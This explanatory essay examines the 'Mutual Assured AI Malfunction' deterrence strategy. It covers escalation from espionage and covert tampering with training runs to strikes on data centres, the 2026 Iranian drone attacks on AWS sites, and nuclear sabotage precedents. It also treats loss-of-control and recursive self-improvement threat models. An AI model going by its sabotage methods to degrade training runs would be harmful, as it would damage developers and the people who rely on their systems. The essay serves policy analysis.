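# Disabling rival AI projects, restricting chips and open-weight models, and making AI chips at home as parts of a deterrence strategy

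## What does the deterrence strategy ask states to do?

Deterrence means keeping a rival from doing something by convincing it that the attempt will fail or do it more harm than good. Nuclear strategy has relied on this idea since the 1950s. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang applied it to artificial intelligence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (posted 7 March 2025, revised 14 April). They argue that any great power will act to stop a rival from building AI strong enough to dominate it, and that each can threaten to wreck the other's project. They recommend that states maintain this mutual threat, and call the condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

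Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and was advising Elon Musk's company xAI on safety when the paper came out. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and left in 2025 to lead Meta's effort to build superintelligence, the kind of project that the paper's strategy would have a rival state disable in some circumstances.

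The strategy is meant to address three dangers. A rival state could use far better AI to gain military and economic dominance. Terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon or to attack power and water systems. Whoever builds the most capable AI could lose control of it, which would endanger every other country.

The strategy asks states to pursue deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is MAIM itself, the threat to disable rival AI projects. Nonproliferation is modelled on how governments handle uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises it, governments would track advanced AI chips, and AI companies would guard their models against theft and make them refuse dangerous requests, much as firms that synthesise DNA screen orders for known pathogens. Competitiveness is a looser group of measures: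 making AI chips at home, using AI in weapons and command systems, setting legal rules for AI agents, and softening the political shock of automation.

### What there is to disable

Developing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, starts with compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. A developer installs tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in a data centre, a building or campus that can draw as much electricity as a city. At the start of the training run, the model is a very long list of random numbers. The model predicts what comes next in a piece of text, and the chips adjust every number slightly to improve its predictions. This process repeats for weeks or months. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to solve problems step by step.

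Training produces a list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips to run them can use and alter the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight, and no one can recall them afterwards.

Outsiders can monitor, disrupt or steal different ingredients of an AI project. They can count and track chips, which are physical objects. A data centre has a fixed location and gives off heat. A training run takes long enough for someone to interfere with it. Weights are harder to control, since a thief can copy them without the owner losing anything. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the strategy, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025), a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, point out that the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to put underground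 easily. They add that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a well-resourced state to get at their secrets.

*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The route to it that the paper presents as most worrying is an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous research in which AI systems design their successors without people doing the work. Today, researchers use AI as an assistant. In the paper's example, a developer builds one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of advances would fit into a year.

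Much of the argument depends on the recursion. Critics of the strategy have objected that the United States and China are only months apart, which doesn't suggest that either will dominate permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could extend a lead of months into one that no rival could close. Human oversight would also be weakest during a recursion. Wang still worries about this. In November 2026, according to News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), Wang wrote that AI could soon conduct AI research on its own and that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

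### The argument, and its nuclear ancestor

The name MAIM is a play on MAD, mutual assured destruction. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had so many nuclear weapons, spread over silos, aircraft and submarines, that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. Whichever side struck first could expect the surviving weapons to destroy it in return, so neither struck. In 1953 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, had already compared the two countries to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Kluth recalls the phrase in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*.

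The case for MAIM runs as follows.

1. A state that alone controls a superintelligence could invent weapons its rivals cannot answer, perhaps including ways to neutralise their nuclear arsenals. The rivals would then survive only at its pleasure.
2. A state that builds a superintelligence and loses control of it also puts its rivals' survival at risk.
3. A rival's project is therefore a mortal threat whether it goes well or badly, and other states have reason to disable it before it is finished.
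4. They are able to. A disabling attack (the authors say "maiming attack") can be anything from covert tampering with a training run to a missile strike on a data centre.
5. Every state can work this out. Each expects its own bid for dominance to meet sabotage, and so holds back.

Taken together, steps 1 and 2 mean that a government has reason to feel threatened if it believes a rival might build a superintelligence, whether or not it thinks anyone could control one. Promises of peaceful use would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States, and it is hard to see what could make the promise binding once the balance of power had gone.

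Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it strikes before a rival's project succeeds, without having been attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference. They call the nuclear parallel pedagogical and offer American action against Iran's nuclear programme as the closer match. Critics, including Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, think the difference is a more serious problem for MAIM than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest.

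Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument for deterrence into three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and estimates how likely each is, with the United States in the lead and China as the worried rival. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney puts the chance that Chinese attacks set American AI back by at least six months at about 60%. If both claims hold, the chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war is also about 60%. The chance that all three hold is therefore roughly 25%. The exact figures are one researcher's judgements and shouldn't be relied on, but the exercise is useful because it shows that the argument as a whole can be unlikely to hold even when each claim is more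 likely than not.

Everything else depends on the first number, which reflects two doubts. Delaney notes that even an early superintelligence might struggle to undo nuclear deterrence. A state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to block missile launches by other means, such as swarms of tiny drones, would probably leave dozens of warheads working. The size of the gap between American and Chinese models also matters to China. If Chinese models stay nearly as good throughout, China never becomes helpless.

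### Is this a description or a recommendation?

The deterrence strategy claims both that MAIM already exists and that states ought to maintain it. A reader could accept the first claim and reject the second.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. The abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. The executive summary, which Hendrycks (2025) reproduced in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says only that states are "already approaching" a dynamic like MAD. The weaker version is much easier to defend. The evidence above makes it plausible that AI projects are vulnerable and that rivals have a motive to attack them, but there is little sign that fear of sabotage now restrains anybody. Kluth, writing in 2026, describes both countries as hurtling forward. A reader of the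 Center for AI Safety's newsletter passed on a sharper version of this objection from the writer Robert Wright. If the logic is right, a rational adversary should already have begun sabotaging American programmes, so the apparent absence of sabotage needs explaining. One possible answer is that the strategy is meant to deter an intelligence recursion and a bid for monopoly, not ordinary progress in AI, but that would mean the threat has not yet been tested.

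The strategy asks states to agree on an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile acts from spying to open war that lets each side see how far the other has gone. It also asks them to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one kills few people. They should discuss which activities would bring a response, let each other see some of what happens inside their data centres, and avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that a rival panics. Hendrycks and Khoja regard these measures as a stopgap that has to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement whose terms they can verify.

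Someone could accept the paper's description of the situation but reject its advice. A person who expects China to attack American data centres might conclude that the United States should bury them, scatter its training runs and promise severe retaliation. Delaney lists steps like these for readers who would rather see the United States race. The moderator who promoted Hendrycks's post on LessWrong admired the paper's candour but complained that it kept presenting hoped-for outcomes as inevitable. The complaint is fair, because a deterrent exists partly because people believe in it, so announcing that MAIM is already here is also an attempt to bring it about.

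### Whom each measure targets

The strategy reserves disabling attacks, and the threat of them, for rival great powers, which in practice means the United States, China and Russia. Any of the three could be the attacker or the target. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it has no other way to compete in AI.

In the paper, chip tracking and limits on open-weight models are aimed at rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks writes in the LessWrong post that denying chips to powerful states is "worth considering", but that the paper concentrates on keeping large amounts of compute away from rogue states and non-state groups. This is because great powers can deter one another, while no one can reliably deter a terrorist cell. Just as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its own fissile material, each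 great power should want the others to keep track of their chips.

The same priority shapes what the strategy requires of AI companies. Hendrycks wants them to secure their model weights against criminals, terrorists and disloyal staff. He considers security against a superpower's spies daunting and much less important. This fits the rest of the strategy, because rivals could not detect a dangerous project early or sabotage it from inside if the laboratory were secure against foreign intelligence services.

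US export controls, by contrast, are aimed mainly at China. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to export advanced AI chips there, and its controls on chip-making equipment have the same main target. Washington has tightened and loosened the rules several times, each time considering how much they hold China back. The paper's case for chip security therefore does not automatically support the existing controls, since a rule could slow China a great deal while leaving smugglers free to supply anyone else, or keep chips from a terrorist group without slowing China. The two aims also conflict somewhat, because Beijing has a reason to help track chips if the purpose is to keep them from terrorists, but much less reason if the same tracking helps Washington cut off Chinese companies.

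Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty. Many of the developers who release them are Chinese, so an American rule alone would miss much of the supply. Rogoff writes in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* that American firms mostly keep their models closed while China has embraced open release, and expects rogue states and terrorists to try to exploit the open models.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Chinese invasion or blockade could cut off the supply to everyone else. As insurance, the strategy calls for chip factories in the United States, a measure that doesn't target anyone.

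### Three strategies the authors reject

The first alternative is to place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects this because it would let terrorists get the same help making weapons as everyone else and would do nothing to stop a reckless project from losing control of its AI.

A voluntary moratorium fails, in their view, because it asks states to give up abilities that their armed forces want. Its supporters expect the great powers to pause once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as hacking. Without a way to check on each other or enforce the deal, each side would also suspect the other of carrying on in secret, and would carry on itself. This objection does not rule out an enforced pause, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage could make a verified halt possible.

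The idea of a voluntary slowdown returned in September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for one, according to *Making AI safer is not impossible* in the Hindustan Times. Amodei said that American companies would need at least a waiver from competition law to slow down together. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that they could slow down whenever they liked. Agreement about the danger among the heads of rival companies is new, but it does not address the deterrence strategy's main objection to a voluntary slowdown, which concerns governments. As Kluth describes it, President Trump believes the United States is narrowly ahead and sees no reason to slow down, while Beijing cannot risk doing so while it is behind.

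The remaining alternative is a national "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one in November 2024. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that such a project would invite the attack that MAIM predicts, because satellites would find the site and the declared aim of lasting supremacy would give China no reason to wait. Hendrycks adds that many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, that many others would fail to get a security clearance, and that protecting the project from a superpower's spies would slow the work.

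As of December 2026, the United States leads in AI, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models. Chinese developers are some months behind but have repeatedly caught up after American advances. If anyone soon makes the bid that MAIM is supposed to deter, it is more likely to be an American company than a Chinese one.

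## How could a state disable a rival's AI project?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder with five rungs for disabling a rival's AI project. The lowest is spying, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them. The top rung, wider hostilities, covers attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get good at the lower rungs so that nobody needs the upper ones, and they think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

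### Spying and covert sabotage

A state can use espionage to learn which rival project matters and where it runs, though espionage doesn't disable the project by itself. An intelligence agency reads developers' messages, breaks into their phones and watches their buildings, usually without the victim noticing. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy at present, since at most AI companies one undiscovered flaw in the staff's phones or chat software would let a spy in. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report that AI companies probably stand at level two or three on a five-level security scale, whose top levels mean withstanding a well-resourced state. They doubt that any quick fix could bring a company to level four or five within a few months.

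A state could covertly sabotage a rival's training run. An insider, planted or blackmailed, could tamper with the training data, the model weights or the factory that makes the chips. Hackers could make chips fail more often than they should, or degrade the run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The victim would lose the weeks of computing that went into the run, and might spend more weeks looking for a mistake in its own code. A precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant.

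This sort of attack is hard to detect because training runs also go wrong without sabotage. Chance affects training at many points, so a developer can't predict exactly how good a model will be, and a mediocre result isn't proof of sabotage. For the same reason, the saboteur may never learn how much of the shortfall it caused. Developers also save copies of a model during training. A developer that notices the damage can return to the last good copy and lose only the work done since, so sabotage does the most harm when it stays hidden until training ends.

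The ladder puts theft of model weights on the same rung, which is a bit odd, since the owner loses only its lead.

Covert sabotage may become less effective with repeated use. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that each side will strengthen its defences while using up its sabotage methods, until perhaps none are left. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. They also note that some dangerous abilities might come from a small amount of further training on an existing model, which would give a rival little warning and little to interfere with. Governments are also slow, so sabotage methods may not be ready when they are wanted.

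Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rich project could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its own systems, and better surveillance to catch malicious insiders. If this worked, an attacker would have only missiles left, a situation the two consider dangerously unstable.

### Open cyberattacks

At the next level of escalation, the attacker no longer minds being noticed. It could disable the chips' cooling systems or the nearby power plant, or delete the project's code. A data centre that loses cooling or power has to stop work until someone restores it. Recovery time depends on what is damaged. A developer can recover deleted code from a backup, but large transformers can take years to replace, as Hendrycks and colleagues note in discussing attacks on power grids. The victim knows at once that something has happened but may need time to establish who did it.

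*Superintelligence Strategy* asks states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks, and its abstract refers to the "relative ease" of sabotaging an AI project. The record of cyberwar doesn't support this very well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that very damaging cyberattacks have been rather few, even in open wars involving states with strong cyber forces. Severely damaging a chosen target seems difficult, even for a capable state. The public record may leave out successes that the victim never recognised as attacks, but it is still the best evidence there is. AI projects also have an unusual amount of money to spend on spare power and cooling and on cutting sensitive systems off from outside networks.

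### Physical strikes: Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, in the first days of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A strike near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that rent out computing on the largest scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

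AWS at first told customers only that "objects" had struck a data centre and caused sparks and fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 of its services in the region were down by then. Late on Monday the company acknowledged that drones had damaged the buildings and cut the power. In places, the water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

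AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of one another. Each zone has its own power and cooling, so that if one fails the others can carry on (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE on the same morning, and a zone in Bahrain lost power. Three large Emirati banks reported disruption, as did the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, several payments firms and the data company Snowflake.

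The outage stayed local, unlike earlier AWS software faults that disrupted services around the world. AWS told customers to move their work to other regions, and many did so quickly. Careem and the payments firms were soon running again. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, restored its site by moving to another AWS region and recovering the missing data from local copies.

At the end of April, 37 AWS services in the UAE were still listed as disrupted, and the company expected repairs to its data centers to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). A second site in Bahrain was damaged that month. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that on 15 September, AWS gave up on recovering data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain, where the whole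 region was in effect offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain spread over several zones, which was more than even AWS's multi-zone services could withstand. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised customers in Bahrain more news in early 2027, according to BOL News' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*.

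Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS supports the American military. The Fars News Agency said the aim was "to identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work, as quoted in Kahn (2026), *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. AWS declined to comment. The US military does use AWS, and several news organisations have reported that it ran Anthropic's model Claude on AWS for intelligence work during the strikes on Iran. Nobody has shown that the sites Iran hit hosted any of this work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the news site DefenseScoop that the Pentagon keeps its more sensitive cloud work in facilities inside the United States, though contractors' data may have been affected.

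Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, find it highly likely in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose. They suggest that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, to disrupt military computing or learn about it, and to make ordinary people feel the war when their payments stopped working. They doubt that Iran expected much military effect. It could hardly have known whose work was running in the buildings, since cloud companies don't publish their client lists and can shift work between sites. The laws of war protect a data centre that serves only civilians, but one that also serves an army can be a lawful target if the military gain outweighs the civilian harm. An attacker usually can't tell which kind it is hitting, so it is hard to know whether a strike is legal.

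The attack had mixed success in scaring investors. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* concludes that it failed to frighten them off. In October 2026, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* reported that more than $100 billion of AI construction in the Gulf was continuing without broad stoppages, but that insurance costs had risen sharply. Tahir Gok, a consultant interviewed for the article, had rated the region among the most robust data centre markets at the start of the year but now wanted to "wait and see".

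The episode tests only part of the strategy, because Iran was not trying to stop an AI project. It does show that ordinary drones can put a data centre out of use for more than half a year. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers, the cooling machines that often stand outside the building, can take a site fully offline. But the targets were in two small countries a short flight from Iran. American data centres are an ocean away from any rival that might want to hit them, and an attacker would have to expect the United States to retaliate.

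Customers with copies of their data elsewhere resumed work within days, while the buildings were still offline. A developer can similarly keep copies of a half-trained model far away, so a missile cannot destroy them all, but the developer would still lose the use of the chips.

### Wider hostilities, and how much compute an attacker must destroy

Suppose a developer trains a model at several sites and can move the work between them. If an attack removes a share *s* of the compute, the run takes 1/(1 − *s*) times as long, because the remaining 1 − *s* has to do the same work. With five equal sites, losing one means *s* = 0.2, and the run takes 25% longer. The table shows the effect on a planned three-month run if the attack comes at the start.

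| Share of compute lost | Length of the run | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.75 months | about 3 weeks |
| 50% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 67% | 9 months | 6 months |
| 80% | 15 months | 1 year |
| 90% | 30 months | 2 years 3 months |

To delay the run by a year, an attacker has to destroy 80% of the compute, or four of the five sites. A six-month delay, the shortest that Delaney counted as a serious setback, requires destroying two-thirds. A later attack has to destroy more, because it slows only the part of the run that remains. If the run is half finished, a year's delay requires destroying 89%.

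These figures are illustrative and omit factors that would push them in both directions. A developer could make up some of the loss by renting chips or taking them away from paying customers. But it would also lose time in the confusion, and links between distant sites may be too slow for the work to move without a penalty. The largest exception is a developer with all its chips on one campus and nowhere else to run the work. For that developer, *s* is 1, and a single successful strike halts the run until it finds new chips.

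In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who works at the research organisation RAND, thinks the threat fails because neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr first made this objection with two RAND colleagues. Whether there are hundreds of targets depends on how widely the work could spread. To destroy 80% of the sites, an attacker would have to hit four if there were five, but 400 if there were 500.

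The newest projects suggest a move toward a few very large sites. Hendrycks and colleagues say that most AI compute is in large data centres. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity, by the Middle East Institute's count. A single 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi was to hold 5 gigawatts, half or more of the total. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) uses 100 megawatts, a fiftieth of that campus's planned capacity, as its example of a hyperscale facility. An attacker could cripple a project that depended on such a campus without striking the hundreds of sites Mazarr describes.

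The United States as a whole is a much harder target. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and it recently announced its third data centre campus in Louisiana. A government that thought a project vital to national survival could also order other companies to hand over their chips. The attacker would then need to destroy 80% of whatever the country could gather, and Mazarr's objection looks right for that case. A limited strike might therefore stop a company with its chips in one or two places, but it probably wouldn't stop a great power determined to carry on.

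If a training run can move to another data centre, a strike on one data centre delays it by only a few weeks, and delaying it by a year takes a bombing campaign. That campaign would be a further escalation. The paper's diagram puts a strike on one data centre on the fourth rung of the escalation ladder and a large-scale attack on many data centres on the fifth, with wider hostilities.

The top rung also includes threats against things other than AI, which would spare the attacker from having to find the chips. Such a threat has to be public to work, and its main obstacle is the victim's ability to respond in kind. In April 2026 Iran did the reverse, threatening a data centre to protect its power plants. It named Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and its partners are building as the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, as a target if the United States attacked those plants, according to DataCentreNews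 UK's *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (2026).

### Can a project be protected?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. They consider burying one but reject the idea. Construction would take three to five times as long, adding several years, and total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be harder than cooling a small one, and enlarging the site tenfold later would be nearly impossible. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during the long construction. They don't show how they calculated the time and cost figures.

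The cost estimate for burying data centres looks too pessimistic. Larry Hall, whose Kansas firm sells space in bunkers, told Semafor (*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*) that building a nuclear-hardened data centre underground in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice the price above ground. PitchBook cites an average of about $10.7 million per megawatt for ordinary construction in 2025, excluding chips and other equipment. At that rate, the shell of a one-gigawatt site would cost nearly $11 billion, and building it underground at twice the price would add another $11 billion. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt is a $30 billion project, so burying it would add just over a third.

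That estimate is rough, and Hall's clients mostly want something much smaller than a gigawatt, so the premium for a huge site that is difficult to cool could be several times higher. Still, a total of several hundred billion dollars implies a project of many gigawatts, and the owner would have to pay for the chips wherever it put them. The objection about time is stronger. A state with a lead of only months can't spend several extra years digging, unless it began long before it needed the site. Even if the computers are buried, their heat has to come out somewhere, so the cooling equipment at the surface remains a target.

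There are cheaper ways to protect buildings above ground. A security company that sells blast-proof panels says in The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that perimeter walls and shielding for the servers would add about 5 to 7% to the cost. Most data centres don't have these protections, since their fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders on foot. Panels might limit the damage from a drone but would do little against the missiles a great power could use.

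The UAE is now trying several of these measures together. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, which cites six people familiar with the plans, reports that the 5-gigawatt campus will probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials are considering putting some sites underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north. The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and will probably include blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling. The first gigawatt would go ahead on the original site with some added protection. Nobody has published a cost, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

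Dispersal makes a project harder to disable. If the 5 gigawatts sat on five equal sites instead of one, an attacker would have to hit four of them to delay a movable training run by a year. Dispersal helps less if the same weapons can reach all the sites. For example, Iran hit two of AWS's separate zones in the UAE in one morning. The United States and China have far more room to spread out than the UAE, and Mazarr recommends that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, build in spare capacity and defend it actively.

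All of this assumes that a training run can move or spread between sites, which is an engineering question. During training, the chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. Links between distant sites are slower than those inside one building, so chips sit idle for longer while they wait for corrections. Methods that let distant groups of chips exchange less data, or exchange it less often, reduce the waiting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such progress, along with better algorithms and faster chips, to make giant data centres unnecessary at some point, even for work beyond the present frontier. They conclude that sabotage could slow AI temporarily but is unlikely to stop it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI development may one day need less compute and less centralisation, but place this in "the far future".

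An intelligence recursion, in which AIs do AI research by themselves, could be harder to disable by destroying buildings than one enormous training run, because its many separate experiments should be easier to spread among sites. Barnett and Scher warn that a state with such AIs might break out past an agreed limit very quickly, even with limited compute. If they are right, the activity that the strategy is most meant to stop could be among the hardest to disable this way.

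Active defence is the remaining option, and how well it works depends on the attacker. Interceptors can shoot down drones like the ones that hit AWS, but supplies can run out, and RUSI's analysts think one of Iran's aims is to drain the Gulf's air defence stocks. Hypersonic missiles are harder to intercept, and the strategy is about attacks by great powers, which could use them.

Hendrycks and colleagues advise against fortifying data centres. They would turn that advice into formal understandings, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed open to the other's attack. The redesigned Emirati campus does the opposite, with buried halls and interceptors. These are meant to protect it from Iran, but the campus is a joint project with American companies, so Chinese planners would have to take its defences into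 account too.

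## How much delay has sabotage of weapons programmes bought?

No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to slow it down yet. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran. Delay is hard to measure in these cases because it requires comparing what a programme did after an attack with what it would have done without one, which nobody can observe. Many of the people who have estimated the delay also had a political interest in the answer.

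### China, 1964

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the United States' consideration of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s as an example of how fear of a rival's breakthrough can tempt a government to strike first. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, writes that President Kennedy seriously considered force, and that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Planning continued under President Johnson. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a strike, and American officials asked Moscow whether it would help, but the Soviets weren't interested.

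In April 1964, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, by the State Department planner Robert Johnson, compared four ways of destroying China's nuclear plants. An overt air attack with conventional bombs would have had to be "relatively heavy", according to a later government summary, *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*. The planners expected a strike to delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, the Los Angeles Times reported. The strike might also have missed sites that American intelligence didn't know about, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

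State Department planners also doubted that a Chinese bomb would matter much. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes their view that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" in America's favour. The planners expected border wars and revolutionary movements to continue as before, and recommended no change of policy. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, concluded that this study had an immediate effect in Washington. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. If a strike had delayed the bomb by four or five years, the test would have come in 1968 or 1969.

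The planners held back because they expected to keep their advantage anyway. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to leave it helpless would not have that reassurance, so we can't infer from the Chinese case what such a government would do. But the case shows that a government can seriously consider a preventive attack on a hostile power, expect it to cause a delay of several years, and still decide that the delay isn't worth attacking for.

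### Osirak and al-Kibar

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iranian jets had attacked it the previous September and done little damage. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes only, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were monitoring it. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three, four or five bombs.

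Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. Harvard's Belfer Center published an analysis arguing that the raid set off a far more focused and determined Iraqi effort, and that Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. The scholars Richard Betts and Dan Reiter have made similar arguments. On this account, the raid did not delay an Iraqi bomb and may have hastened it.

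Defenders of the raid answer that Iraq never got a bomb. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, wrote that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its programme after Israel bombed it. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this deeply misleading at best, because it ignores what Iraq did in the 1980s. A better reply is that France, until then a critical supplier, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid, as Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) point out in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. Iraq had to start again by a harder route, and ten years later it still had no weapon. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier.

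Both accounts could be partly right, so the delay could be anywhere from several years to none. It seems clear that Iraq replaced a reactor that inspectors visited with plants that outsiders didn't know about. American bombers missed some of those plants in 1991 because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were. UN inspectors found and dismantled much of the programme after the war.

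Israel's strike on Syria in September 2007 worked better. Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help and had not yet started it up. President Bush had turned down an Israeli request to bomb it. He later wrote that the mission would have been easy, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor alone and heavily damaged it. Syria then bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Few governments complained about the strike. Fuhrmann does not estimate the delay, and it would be hard to do so because Syria is not known to have tried again and fell into civil war four years later. Conditions were about as favourable as an attacker could hope for, with a single unfinished site that depended on foreign help.

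### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-known case of covert sabotage by computer, was a worm that infected the equipment controlling the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It made them spin too fast or too slowly while showing the operators normal readings. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet had broken about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months. According to IAEA figures, Natanz made more low-enriched uranium each month in the spring of 2010 than in the autumn of 2009. Internal Obama administration estimates, reported in 2012, nevertheless put the setback at 18 months to two years.

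These can both be true if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, and some of the harm may have come from engineers losing trust in their machines. But outsiders can check only the output figures, which suggest a short interruption. The damage was also modest. An AI developer that lost a ninth of its chips would need an eighth longer to finish a training run, or about 11 extra days on a three-month run. After Stuxnet became public in the summer of 2010, Iran knew what to look for.

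### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States later struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Together they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been running. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* judges that many of about 18,000 working centrifuges are probably gone. Nearly 4,000 idle ones may be salvageable, because a centrifuge that isn't spinning survives a blast better. Iran also lost its only plant for turning uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges need, and Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists.

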